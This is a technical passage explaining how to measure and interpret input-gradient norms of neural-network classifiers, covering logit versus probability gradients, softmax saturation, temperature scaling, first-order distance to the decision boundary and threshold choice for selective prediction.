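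Suppose we add ten times the brightness of the first pixel to each of the three logits. The Jacobian's rows become (13, 4), (13, 0) and (10, 0). The squared gradient norm of the top logit rises from 25 to 185, and the sum of the squared gradient norms over all three logits rises from 34 to 454. The other figures in the table do not change.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier altered so that its logits depended strongly on one position in a late layer but its probabilities stayed the same. Heatmaps based on logit gradients, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction, then looked much the same whichever class the network assigned. A mismatch can also occur without tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes inputs where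 small changes shift all the logits equally, so the probability gradient is zero while the logit gradient can be any size.

Anything common to all the rows cancels in the probability gradient, because the rows enter it only as differences. For class c, the gradient equals p_c times the sum over the other classes k of p_k × (row c − row k). *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding identity for Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method.

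Subtracting the logits' average over the classes before differentiating is a simple way to remove the ambiguity while still using logits. The squared norm for all the logits is then 16.7 both before and after the tampering. No one deliberately adds such functions in ordinary training, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that the logit gradients of standard networks are highly structured. However, cross-entropy loss does not discourage a shared component, so a difference between two networks' raw logit norms may be unrelated to their predictions.

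### Why the norm is squared

The squared norm measures how much a network's output changes, on average, when random noise disturbs the input. Let J be the Jacobian and let δ be a list of independent Gaussian noise values, one per input coordinate, each with mean 0 and variance e. If the noise is small, output i changes by about

J_i1 δ_1 + J_i2 δ_2 + J_i3 δ_3 + …

Squaring this sum produces squares, such as J_i1² δ_1², and cross terms, such as J_i1 J_i2 δ_1 δ_2. The average of δ_1² is e. The average of δ_1 δ_2 is zero, because the two noise values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Only the squares survive, and adding them up over all outputs gives

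expected squared change in the output ≈ e × (sum of all J_ij²) = e‖J‖²

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel has a variance of 0.0001. For the two-pixel photograph, the expected squared change in the logits is therefore 0.0001 × 34 = 0.0034, and a typical change is about 0.06.

The derivation treats the network as linear near the input. ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, are exactly linear within regions of the input space. For these networks, the formula is exact if the noise stays inside one region, but it can be badly wrong if the noise crosses into another.

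The input-gradient norm also describes the effect of random noise, which is much smaller than that of a deliberate change of the same length. Suppose a network has 150,528 input coordinates and a single output whose gradient has length 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate has a length of about 3.9, but it typically changes the output by only 0.01 because almost all of it is perpendicular to the gradient. A change of length 3.9 along the gradient would change the output by 3.9 if the slope stayed constant.

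### Averaging over data, and geometric complexity

The usual summary for a dataset is the average of the squared norm over its examples. Mathematicians use a similar quantity, the Dirichlet energy, which integrates the squared gradient of a function over a region and so measures how much the function varies there. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, replaced the integral with an average over the data points and called the result the discrete Dirichlet energy. Their formula includes a factor of one half. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, dropped that factor, applied the formula to the logits and named it geometric complexity:

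geometric complexity = (1/n) × (‖J(x_1)‖² + ‖J(x_2)‖² + … + ‖J(x_n)‖²)

Here J(x_i) is the Jacobian of the logits at the i-th of n examples. The name comes from the case of a single input and a single output, where the function's graph is a curve. A stretch of curve with slope s is √(1 + s²) times as long as the horizontal distance it covers. For gentle slopes this factor is about 1 + s²/2, so a low Dirichlet energy means a short curve. The approximation is poor for steep slopes. At a slope of 10, it gives 51, while the true factor is 10.05.

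For a linear model, z = Ax + b, the Jacobian is A at every input. The geometric complexity is therefore the sum of the squared entries of A, regardless of the data and b. If the two-pixel network were linear everywhere, its geometric complexity would be 34 on any set of photographs. Doubling A and b would raise it to 136 without changing any predicted class.

A ReLU network applies a different matrix in each of its linear regions, and its geometric complexity is the average of the matrices' squared norms, weighted by the share of examples in each region. If 90% of the examples fall where the squared norm is 1 and 10% where it is 100, the geometric complexity is 10.9. This is why Dherin and colleagues recommend using a large batch to approximate the full dataset. This works if the batch contains examples from each kind of region in roughly the right proportion.

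An average of the squared gradient norm over data points can differ greatly from the integral it replaces. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, show that a type of spline model can fit its training data perfectly while its Dirichlet energy over the whole input space is exponentially small. The model varies only near the training points, and in high dimensions those neighbourhoods occupy almost none of the space. In 100 dimensions, for example, a box half as wide as the unit cube in every direction fills less than 10⁻³⁰ of the cube's volume.

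The average over data avoids that problem but does not describe the function between the data points. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of a trained digit classifier along a closed path through three training images and found that it dropped sharply near each image. A norm measured on training examples may therefore be lower than one measured elsewhere, so a report should state which examples it used. Novak and colleagues averaged over test examples, while Dherin and colleagues used the training set.

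The two groups also averaged different quantities. Novak and colleagues averaged the norm itself, without squaring it. If two examples have norms of 1 and 9, the mean norm is 5, but the mean squared norm is 41, whose square root is 6.4.

### One backward pass per output

Software for training neural networks computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts from one number and works backwards through the layers to find its derivative with respect to everything it depends on. One backward pass therefore handles one scalar output, such as the loss or the logit margin, and it can process a whole batch of examples at once:

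1. Put the network in evaluation mode and tell the software to track gradients for the input pixels.
2. Run the batch forward and compute the chosen scalar for each example.
3. Add up the scalars over the batch and run one backward pass from the total to the pixels.
4. For each example, square the derivatives and add them up over all pixels and channels.
5. Average over the examples.

The scalars can be summed because, in evaluation mode, one photograph has no effect on another's output. The derivative of the sum with respect to a photograph's pixels is therefore the derivative of that photograph's own scalar.

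Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand for ImageNet. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use random projections instead. They multiply each logit by a random number, add up the products, and differentiate the sum in a single pass. The squared norm of that gradient, suitably scaled, equals ‖J‖² on average.

The two-pixel network shows why. Suppose each random number is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When the numbers for cat and dog have the same sign, the gradient is (6, 4) or its negative, with a squared norm of 52. When their signs differ, it is (0, 4) or its negative, with a squared norm of 16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average squared norm is 34.

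The estimate needs no correction when the random numbers are random signs or standard Gaussians. Hoffman and colleagues instead rescale the random vector to length 1, so the estimate must be multiplied by the number of classes. Their derivation and algorithm include this factor, but one of their printed formulas omits it, and *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) repeats that formula. Omitting the factor from a training penalty only rescales a tuning constant, but it makes a measured squared norm 10 times too small with ten classes and 1,000 times too small on ImageNet.

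A single projection gives a noisy estimate for one example. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of its mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) for C classes. With ten classes this is 1.5, so the typical error can be as large as 122%. Averaging over 1,000 examples with similar norms reduces this error to about 4%.

Estimating the norm for each individual example with projections can take more computation than calculating it exactly. With ten classes, guaranteeing a typical error of 10% takes 150 projections, while ten ordinary passes give the exact norm. With a thousand classes, it takes about 200 projections, which is still a fifth of the computation needed for the exact norm.

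One can also choose a random direction in pixel space and measure how much the logits change along it. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, describe both approaches and prefer to randomize on the output side, because that reuses the forward pass they have already run, while randomizing on the input side needs another one.

### Checking the gradient by nudging the input

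A finite-difference check compares the computed gradient with the measured effect of a small change in the input. For a random direction u of length 1 and a small h, the difference between the outputs at x + hu and x − hu, divided by 2h, should equal the dot product of the gradient and u. For the two-pixel network, the logit margin has the gradient (0, 4), so it should change by 3.2 per unit along the direction (0.6, 0.8). With h = 0.01, the margins are 1.032 and 0.968, and their difference divided by 0.02 is 3.2.

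The finite-difference step must be small enough to limit the effect of the network's curvature but large enough to limit rounding error. 32-bit arithmetic stores a logit near 10 to about one part in ten million, so a step of 0.000001 can put the result off by about 0.5. Running the check in 64-bit arithmetic removes most of the rounding error.

One can check the full Jacobian by using the noise formula to estimate its norm. Walker and colleagues show that the average squared change in the output, divided by the noise variance, approaches ‖J‖² as the noise shrinks. With 200 noise samples, the typical error is at most about 10%, which is small enough to reveal a missing factor of ten. One should add the noise to the original pixels, before any preprocessing, because otherwise the check will miss mistakes in the units.

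### Errors that change the number

The most damaging mistake is to differentiate the loss that training code already computes, which is usually an average over the batch. With a batch of 128, this divides each example's gradient by 128 and its squared norm by 16,384. The divisor also changes with batch size. A test set of 10,000 images splits into 78 batches of 128 and a last batch of 16, whose squared norms are divided by only 256. Each of those 16 images then counts 64 times as much as an image in a full batch, and together they make up about 9% of the total squared norm if all the true norms are similar.

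Preprocessing has a smaller but more common effect. Most pipelines subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 0.01 in the original pixel becomes a change of 0.04 in the network's input. The gradient with respect to the network's input is therefore a quarter of the gradient with respect to the original pixel, and its square is a sixteenth. In Hoffman and colleagues' pipelines, preprocessing reduces the squared gradient by a factor of about 10.5 for handwritten digits, 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

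Differences in pixel preprocessing can distort comparisons between classifiers. Hoffman and colleagues report a Jacobian norm of 32.9 for their digit classifier and 115.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, a ratio of 3.5. If both norms were computed with respect to preprocessed pixels, converting them to the original 0-to-1 pixel scale gives 107 and 230, a ratio of 2.2.

In training mode, batch normalisation rescales features using the mean and variance of the current batch, which breaks the assumption that examples do not affect one another. If a layer only subtracts the batch mean, a batch of two inputs, a and b, gives outputs (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which always sum to zero. The gradient of that sum is therefore zero for both inputs, even though each output depends on both. Evaluation mode avoids this problem by using fixed statistics saved during training. It also switches off dropout, which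 randomly removes features during training and would make the gradient different on every run.

Rounding can corrupt loss gradients for very confident predictions. When 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to 1, the usual calculation drops the predicted class's term from the gradient. If the two-pixel network had only the cat and dog classes, the loss gradient for a very confident "cat" should be proportional to (0, −4), the dog row minus the cat row. The computed gradient would instead be proportional to (3, 0), which is perpendicular to the correct one. This rounding starts at a logit margin of about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic and about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

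Even when the code is correct, a few examples can dominate the mean. If 990 examples have a squared norm of 1 and ten have a squared norm of 10,000, the mean is 101 and the median is 1. A random batch of 100 from this dataset has about a 35% chance of containing none of the ten large-norm examples, in which case its mean is 1. Novak and colleagues found Jacobian norms that differed by many orders of magnitude between test images, so such a spread is realistic. The median and a high percentile, such as the 95th, should accompany the mean.

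### Text

Words can't change by small amounts as pixel values can, so one can't take a gradient with respect to them directly. But a language model first looks up each token in a table that gives it a list of numbers, its embedding, and one can take gradients with respect to those numbers. Walker and colleagues do this for a small transformer (the network design behind current language models) trained on modular addition, measuring how the logits at the last token change with the embeddings.

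A small change to an embedding usually does not correspond to any text, because the resulting vector matches no entry in the embedding table. Replacing one word with another is a large change, and the gradient at the original embedding may predict its effect poorly. A low norm therefore does not show that a text classifier is stable when someone replaces a word with a synonym.

The scale of the embeddings is also arbitrary. Pixels share a scale from black to white, but each network learns its own embeddings. If the first layer multiplies the embeddings by a weight matrix, making the embeddings ten times larger and those weights ten times smaller leaves every output unchanged but reduces the squared gradient norm 100-fold. Comparing two language models by this norm makes sense only after removing the scale, for example by multiplying each gradient norm by the typical length of that model's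 embeddings. The norm also adds up over tokens, so texts of different lengths need separate treatment.

### Gradients with respect to the weights

Some uncertainty scores use the gradient with respect to the network's weights instead of its input. In *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018) differentiate the loss at the predicted label with respect to the weights. They interpret a large gradient as a sign that the network would need a lot of retraining if its prediction were true, and treat this "re-learning-stress" as uncertainty.

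The linear model z = Wx + b shows how the input gradient differs from the weight gradient. Let r be the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the label. For the cat photograph, r is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090). The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is Wᵀr. The gradient with respect to W is rxᵀ, and for this photograph its squared norm is 0.18 times the squared length of x. An all-black photograph, whose pixels are all zero, would have a gradient of zero for W even if the model were extremely sensitive to its pixels.

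For deep networks, Dherin, Munn and Barrett prove that the squared norm of the weight gradient is at least the squared norm of the input gradient times a factor that depends on the sizes of the layers' weights and activations. This factor tends to shrink during training as the weights grow, so a large input gradient late in training need not imply a large weight gradient.

Weight gradients take more work to compute for individual examples than input gradients do. One backward pass through a batch computes a separate input gradient for each example, but it sums the weight gradients over the batch because all the examples share the same weights. Computing a separate weight gradient for each example takes one pass per example or special software.

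The extra computation helped little in Oberdiek and colleagues' tests. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and used each score to separate right from wrong predictions. The average AUROC was 0.978 for the norm of the weight gradient, 0.978 for top-class probability and 0.977 for entropy. In separating correctly classified digits from letters, which were not in the training data, the weight-gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.873 and entropy 0.884.

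## Separating sensitivity from confidence when the three are read together

A confident classifier tends to have small probability gradients even when its logits respond strongly to the input, because small changes in the logits barely affect the probabilities when one class holds nearly all of the probability. A low gradient norm in a confident classifier is therefore weak evidence of stability.

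Margin and entropy overlap even more. For two classes, *Semi-Supervised Mixture Models under the Concept of Missing at Radom* (2026) gives the approximation H ≈ ln 2 − (probability margin)²/2. It works well for near-ties, matching the exact entropy of 0.673 nats at a margin of 0.2, but at 0.76 it gives 0.40 nats where the exact value is 0.37. With more classes the two measures can disagree, but in confident networks they seldom do. *ShiftGuard* (2026) studied a ten-class image classifier whose average top-class probability was 0.98. The correlation between its rankings of the test images by top-class probability and by entropy rounded to 1.000.

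### Softmax saturation with two classes

Let m be the logit of class A minus the logit of class B, and let p be the probability of class A. Softmax gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and differentiating this gives dp/dm = p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to the input x is

∇p = p(1 − p) × ∇m

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9, 0.0099 at p = 0.99 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. Because of this saturation, the probability gradient is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at the boundary if the logit gradient has the same length at both points.

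The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also depends on the label. If the label is A, the loss is −ln p and its gradient is −(1 − p)∇m, which shrinks as p approaches 1. If the label is B, the gradient is p∇m, which approaches the full logit-margin gradient. Because of this saturation, a confident prediction that matches the label can have a small loss gradient even when its logit margin is sensitive to the input, while confident errors keep a large loss gradient.

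### A linear example

Suppose a classifier with two inputs and two classes has a logit of 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂ for class A and a logit that is always zero for class B. The weights (1.2, 1.6) have length 2. The boundary is the line 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂ = 0, and the point (0.6, 0.8) lies at distance 1 from it. Multiplying both weights by 5 gives (6, 8), with length 10. The new boundary, 6x₁ + 8x₂ = 0, is the same line, so every point keeps its predicted class and its distance from the boundary.

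| Measure at the point (0.6, 0.8) | Original weights | Weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of class A | 0.881 | 0.99995 |
| Probability margin | 0.762 | 0.9999 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.365 | 0.0005 |
| Probability-gradient norm | 0.21 | 0.00045 |
| Loss-gradient norm, label A | 0.24 | 0.00045 |
| Loss-gradient norm, label B | 1.76 | 10.0 |
| Logit margin | 2 | 10 |
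| Logit-margin-gradient norm | 2 | 10 |

The rescaled classifier looks more decisive and more stable when measured by margin, entropy and probability gradient, but five times as sensitive when measured by the logit-margin gradient. Yet the same change to the input flips the predictions of both the original and the rescaled classifier.

The probability gradient is also a poor guide to the effect of larger moves. Moving the point 0.9 units towards the boundary lowers the rescaled classifier's probability from 0.99995 to 0.73, a drop of 0.27. Extrapolating from the gradient at the starting point gives a drop of about 0.0004, more than 600 times too small, because the point starts on the flat part of the softmax curve and moves onto the steep part.

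Raising the logit scale can either increase or reduce the probability gradient. At distance 1 from the boundary, the gradient norm rises with the length of the weight vector until that length is about 1.54, and then falls. Weight vectors of length 1.15 and 2 both give a gradient norm of 0.21, but p is 0.76 for the first and 0.88 for the second. At the boundary, the gradient norm grows in proportion to the length of the weight vector.

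The average input-gradient norm over a dataset can move in the opposite direction to the norms of nearly all its examples. Suppose 99 points lie at distance 1 from the boundary and one lies exactly on it. Multiplying the weights by 5 reduces the squared norm of the probability gradient from 0.044 to almost zero at each of the 99 points, but raises it from 0.25 to 6.25 at the remaining point. The mean squared norm rises from 0.046 to 0.063, while the median falls by a factor of more than 200,000.

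### More than two classes

With several classes, the probabilities still respond less to changes in the logits as one class's probability approaches 1. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that, for any network, if every logit changes by at most a small amount h, no probability changes by more than h times the largest value of 2p(1 − p) among the classes. This limit is about 0.02h when the top class has probability 0.99, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5h when two classes are tied at one half.

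*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) derives the same maximum of one half from a variance. If a class is drawn at random from the predicted distribution, the variance of its logit change measures how strongly the probabilities respond to the change in logits. When one class has nearly all the probability, almost every draw gives that class, so the variance is close to zero. The variance is also zero when all the logits change equally, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

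Novak and colleagues used a similar argument to relate the probability gradient to the loss. Let p_y be the probability of the true class y and J_y its gradient with respect to the input. The earlier formula for a probability's gradient can be rewritten as

J_y = p_y × (gradient of logit y − average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities)

The squared length of J_y contains the squared length of each logit's gradient and cross terms, which are products of different logits' gradients. Novak and colleagues dropped the cross terms. They also assumed that every logit's gradient has about the same squared length M, for every class and every input. With these two simplifications,

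‖J_y‖² ≈ M p_y² × [(1 − p_y)² + sum of the other classes' squared probabilities]

The sum of squares is smallest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, and largest when one class has all of it. For n classes, this gives approximate bounds:

√(n/(n − 1)) × √M × p_y(1 − p_y) ≲ ‖J_y‖ ≲ √2 × √M × p_y(1 − p_y)

With ten classes, the upper bound is only about a third larger than the lower one. The factor p_y(1 − p_y) is the two-class factor applied to the true class. Since the loss l equals −ln p_y, the factor equals e^(−l)(1 − e^(−l)). It is zero at zero loss, peaks at a loss of 0.69, where the true class has a probability of one half, and falls towards zero as the loss grows further.

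Novak and colleagues compared these bounds with measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using a fully connected network that classified all its training images correctly. The measured norms followed the predicted curve closely.

Computing J_y requires the true class. The norm of the full Jacobian of the probabilities can be computed without a label, but it is less closely related to the loss. Suppose two ten-class predictions both give the true class a probability of 0.01, so both have a loss of 4.6. One puts the remaining 0.99 on a single wrong class, while the other gives each of the nine wrong classes 0.11. Under the same simplifications, the norm of the full Jacobian is about 0.02√M for the confident error and 0.31√M for the undecided one.

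A correct prediction with 0.99 on the true class and 0.01 on one rival also has a norm of 0.02√M. The norm therefore cannot distinguish a confident error from an equally confident correct answer unless their logit gradients differ. In the experiments, some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. This fits the formula, because the norm is largest when several classes share the probability, and errors are common in such cases. It therefore makes sense to check predictions with high norms, but not to trust a prediction because its norm is low.

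The two simplifications can fail badly on a particular input. For the two-pixel cat photograph, the squared lengths of the three logit gradients are 25, 9 and 0, far from equal. The exact squared length of the cat probability's gradient is 0.83, but leaving out the cross terms gives 1.48. Adding ten times the first pixel's brightness to every logit raises the approximate value to 14.0 and leaves the exact one at 0.83.

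Novak and colleagues justify the equal-length assumption by noting that in very wide networks the entries of the logit Jacobian behave like independent random draws. Independence would also make the cross terms average to zero. Trained networks have finite width and their logits share features, so the relation is better suited to explaining the overall pattern than to correcting a single measurement.

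### Temperature scaling is the same operation

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T. Multiplying the weights by 5 in the linear example is the same as setting T to 0.2. Guo and colleagues note that the probabilities approach a uniform distribution as T grows, and that all the probability goes to one class as T approaches zero. Calibrating a network with T = 2 halves its logit margins and logit gradients, and changes its probability gradients by a factor that varies with the input.

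Logit margins keep their ranking, because dividing every margin by the same number can't change their order. With two classes, the top-class probability depends only on the logit margin, so its ranking stays the same as well. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show why this fails with more classes. They write the top-class probability as

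1 / (1 + sum over the other classes of e^(−d/T))

where d is the gap between the top logit and that class's logit. Changing T changes how much the distant rivals count relative to the runner-up. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with three images and four classes.

| Image | Probabilities at T = 1 | Top-class probability at T = 0.3 | At T = 1 | At T = 3 | Logit margin at T = 1 |
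|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.594 | 0.450 | 0.328 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.771 | 0.400 | 0.296 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.30, 0.38, 0.26, 0.06 | 0.575 | 0.380 | 0.299 | 0.24 |

The classifier is most confident about image A at T = 1, image B at T = 0.3, and image A again at T = 3, where it is least confident about B. Image B has a clear lead over three equal rivals, while image A has one close rival and two distant ones. At very low temperatures, only the closest rival affects the top-class probability, so the ranking by that probability approaches the ranking by logit margin (B, C, A). At very high temperatures, it approaches the ranking by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit (A, C, B).

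How much this matters in practice depends on the temperature. Kalita and Singh state that temperature scaling leaves the ranking by top-class probability unchanged, which is exactly true only for two classes. It was nearly true in their tests with more classes, where the average AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 0.876 both before and after scaling. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made three network designs better calibrated but hardly improved the choice of which predictions to withhold.

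*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found a larger effect in networks trained by predictive coding, an alternative to ordinary backpropagation. Rescaling their logits with a temperature of about 15 lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over ten training runs. Most of the loss came between T = 1 and T = 10, and the AUROC then levelled off at about 0.784, as one would expect once the ranking has settled into its high-temperature order.

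Changing the temperature from T = 1 to T = 15 reorders every pair of predictions that swap places at a temperature in between. The reordering is therefore likely to be slight for temperatures near 1 but can be considerable for extreme ones. Rabanser and Papernot argue that it affects very few inputs because any two predictions swap places only at isolated temperatures, but this reasoning applies only to a single pair. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) sensibly reports its confidence-based results separately for raw and temperature-scaled probabilities.

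### Reporting logit and probability gradients together

Reporting the gradient norms of both the logit margin and the probability makes saturation visible. In the linear example, the logit-margin norm rises from 2 to 10 while the probability norm falls from 0.21 to 0.00045. With two classes, dividing a published probability gradient by p(1 − p) recovers the logit-margin gradient (0.21/0.105 = 2 and 0.00045/0.000045 = 10). This requires each example's unrounded probability, so dataset averages are not enough.

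With more than two classes, the gradient of the logit margin is better to read alongside margin and entropy than the gradient of the top logit. Subtracting one logit from the other removes any component shared by all the logits, which is the source of the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out.

Robustness tests that rely on the loss gradient alone have given misleading results. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) examined a published CIFAR-10 network with a standard attack, which follows the loss gradient to find a small change to the image that flips the prediction. For correctly classified images, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so the attack could not use it and the network looked more robust than it was. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients without changing the network's predictions,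 and the attack then gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robustness.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that the loss gradient of a correctly classified input approaches zero as the logit scale grows without limit. In a computer, rounding makes it exactly zero at some finite scale. The paper's own attack uses gradients of logit differences and gives the same result at every scale.

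Logit gradients grow in proportion to the scale of the logits, so a network with a logit-gradient norm of 10 does not necessarily change its predictions more easily than one with a norm of 2.

### Dividing the logit margin by its gradient

Dividing the logit margin by the norm of its gradient cancels the scale of the logits. In the linear example, the ratio is 2/2 = 1 before the rescaling and 10/10 = 1 after it, and the true distance to the boundary is 1 in both cases. The ratio estimates how far the input must move to make the two logits equal, assuming the gap between them keeps shrinking at its current rate.

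*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes two quantities that people often call "the margin". The logit margin is a gap between outputs, while the input-space margin is the distance from an input to the decision boundary. Dividing the logit margin by the norm of its input gradient gives an estimate of the input-space margin. This estimate is in the units of the input, so it also depends on how the pixels are preprocessed.

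With several classes, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each rival class, subtract its logit from the top logit.
2. Compute the gradient of that difference with respect to the input.
3. Divide the difference by the norm of its gradient.
4. Take the smallest result over all the rivals.

For the cat photograph, the estimated distance to the dog boundary is 0.25, as before. The gap to fox is 2 and its gradient is (3, 4), so the fox boundary is farther, at an estimated distance of 0.4. But if the fox logit fell by 3 per unit of the first pixel and 4 per unit of the second, instead of staying constant, the gradient of the gap to fox would be (6, 8), with norm 10. The estimated distance to the fox boundary would then be 0.2, making it nearer than the dog boundary although fox is the least probable class. Checking only the runner-up saves computation but can overestimate the distance to the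 nearest boundary.

*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) computes the same ratio at the input and at hidden layers. Hidden-layer distances have the same scale problem as gradients with respect to embeddings, because rescaling a layer's values and compensating in the next layer changes the distances but not the predictions. The paper therefore divides each layer's distances by a measure of how spread out that layer's values are. Distances at the input do not have this problem, because rescaling inside the network does not change the input.

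The first-order distance is an estimate, not a guarantee. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) found violations of the radius implied by such a score for a text-generating model.

### Comparing gradients at equal confidence

Another way to remove the effect of saturation is to compare gradients only between predictions with similar confidence. With two classes, predictions with equal p have the same factor p(1 − p), so any difference in their probability gradients comes from their logit gradients. They also have the same logit margin, so the one with the larger gradient norm has the smaller estimated distance to the decision boundary.

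*A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the input-gradient norms of two groups of images within confidence bins. The norms fell as confidence rose, but a gap between the groups remained inside the bins, so differences in confidence couldn't fully explain the gap.

Matching can also make an apparent difference disappear. Kalita and Singh tested whether mild alterations move the logits of wrongly classified images farther than those of correctly classified ones. They sorted the images of each run into ten groups by logit margin and compared images within each group. The AUROC averaged 0.515 over 84 runs, barely better than guessing, and exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of them. Label stability separated right from wrong with an AUROC of about 0.70 over all images but only 0.535 within the groups. On clean data, the margin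 therefore already contained most of the information that stability gave about errors.

The choice of bins matters for very confident predictions. In a bin covering top-class probabilities from 0.99 to 1, p(1 − p) is about 100 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.9999, so two groups can have very different probability gradients purely because one is more saturated. Binning by logit margin avoids this, as does using many bins with equal numbers of predictions. One should also leave out bins with very few examples of either group. Kalita and Singh required at least five right and five wrong predictions per bin.

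Matching by confidence does not remove differences in logit scale between networks. In the linear example, the original classifier gives a probability of 0.881 at distance 1 from the boundary, while the rescaled one gives the same probability at distance 0.2. The probability gradients at those points are 0.21 and 1.05, so the rescaled classifier appears five times as sensitive even though the two boundaries are identical. It is better to compare networks by their first-order distances on the same inputs. This matters when the networks were trained with different losses, since the loss affects the logit scale.

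### What each combination can mean

The table gives a two-class example of each combination of confidence and sensitivity. The high-confidence examples have a logit margin of 10, which gives a probability margin of 0.9999 and an entropy of 0.0005 nats. The low-confidence examples have a logit margin of 0.5, which gives a probability margin of 0.24 and an entropy of 0.66 nats. The steep examples have a logit-margin gradient of norm 10, and the gentle ones have one of norm 0.5.

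| Confidence | Logit gradient | Probability-gradient norm | First-order distance | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Gentle | 0.00002 | 20 | The input is probably far from the boundary. The prediction may still be wrong. |
| High | Steep | 0.00045 | 1 | Saturation hides the sensitivity. The logit scale may be large, or the input may be close to the boundary. |
| Low | Steep | 2.35 | 0.05 | A small change may flip the prediction. The true class may also be hard to determine. |
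| Low | Gentle | 0.12 | 1 | The network may have a small logit scale or too little training, or the input may give it little to go on. |

The high-confidence steep example and the low-confidence gentle one are equally far from the boundary, and multiplying the second example's logits by 20 would turn it into the first. Neither confidence nor gradient norm alone is enough to tell whether an input is close to the boundary or the network has a different logit scale.

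Kalita and Singh describe a low-confidence network whose final classification layer they trained for only 50 steps on ten classes. Its accuracy was 79%, but its average top-class probability was only 0.255. Its label stability was 0.91, compared with 0.94 for a fully trained layer, and its probabilities barely moved when the images changed. The gap between accuracy and confidence revealed the problem, which the sensitivity of the probabilities alone would not have shown.

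If a report gives only the probability gradient alongside confidence, two combinations are more informative than the others. The first is high confidence with a large probability gradient, which is unusual and worth investigating. With two classes, a probability of 0.95 and a probability-gradient norm of 1 imply a logit-margin gradient of 21 and an estimated distance of only 0.14 to the decision boundary. The second is low confidence with a small probability gradient. Here p(1 − p) is near its maximum, so the gradient can be small only if the logits themselves are changing slowly. High confidence with a small probability gradient is little evidence of stability, because saturation produces it by default.

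## Finding wrong predictions on data like the training data

Suppose a clinic wants a classifier to handle the straightforward retinal scans and leave the doubtful ones to a doctor. The clinic needs a score that ranks predictions by how likely they are to be right, and a threshold below which the system refers the scan instead of answering. Researchers call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

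AUROC summarises the whole ranking, but the clinic will use a single threshold, so it also needs to know the selective risk at its planned coverage. Many papers plot risk against coverage and report the area under that curve (AURC), where lower is better. Unlike AUROC, AURC depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. Kalita and Singh ranked predictions by top-class probability and got an AURC of 0.004 on STL-10 and 0.174 on the retinal scans of OCTMNIST, where the networks made far more errors. AURC is therefore useful for comparing scores on one classifier, but not for comparing classifiers.

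### Setting a threshold on held-out data

The usual way to choose a threshold is to collect labelled examples not used in training, sort them by score, and count the errors each threshold lets through. The table shows this for ten images sorted by probability margin.

| Margin | Prediction | Coverage if the threshold is here | Errors among answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
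| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.93 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.85 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.74 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.60 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.41 | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.22 | Right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.08 | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

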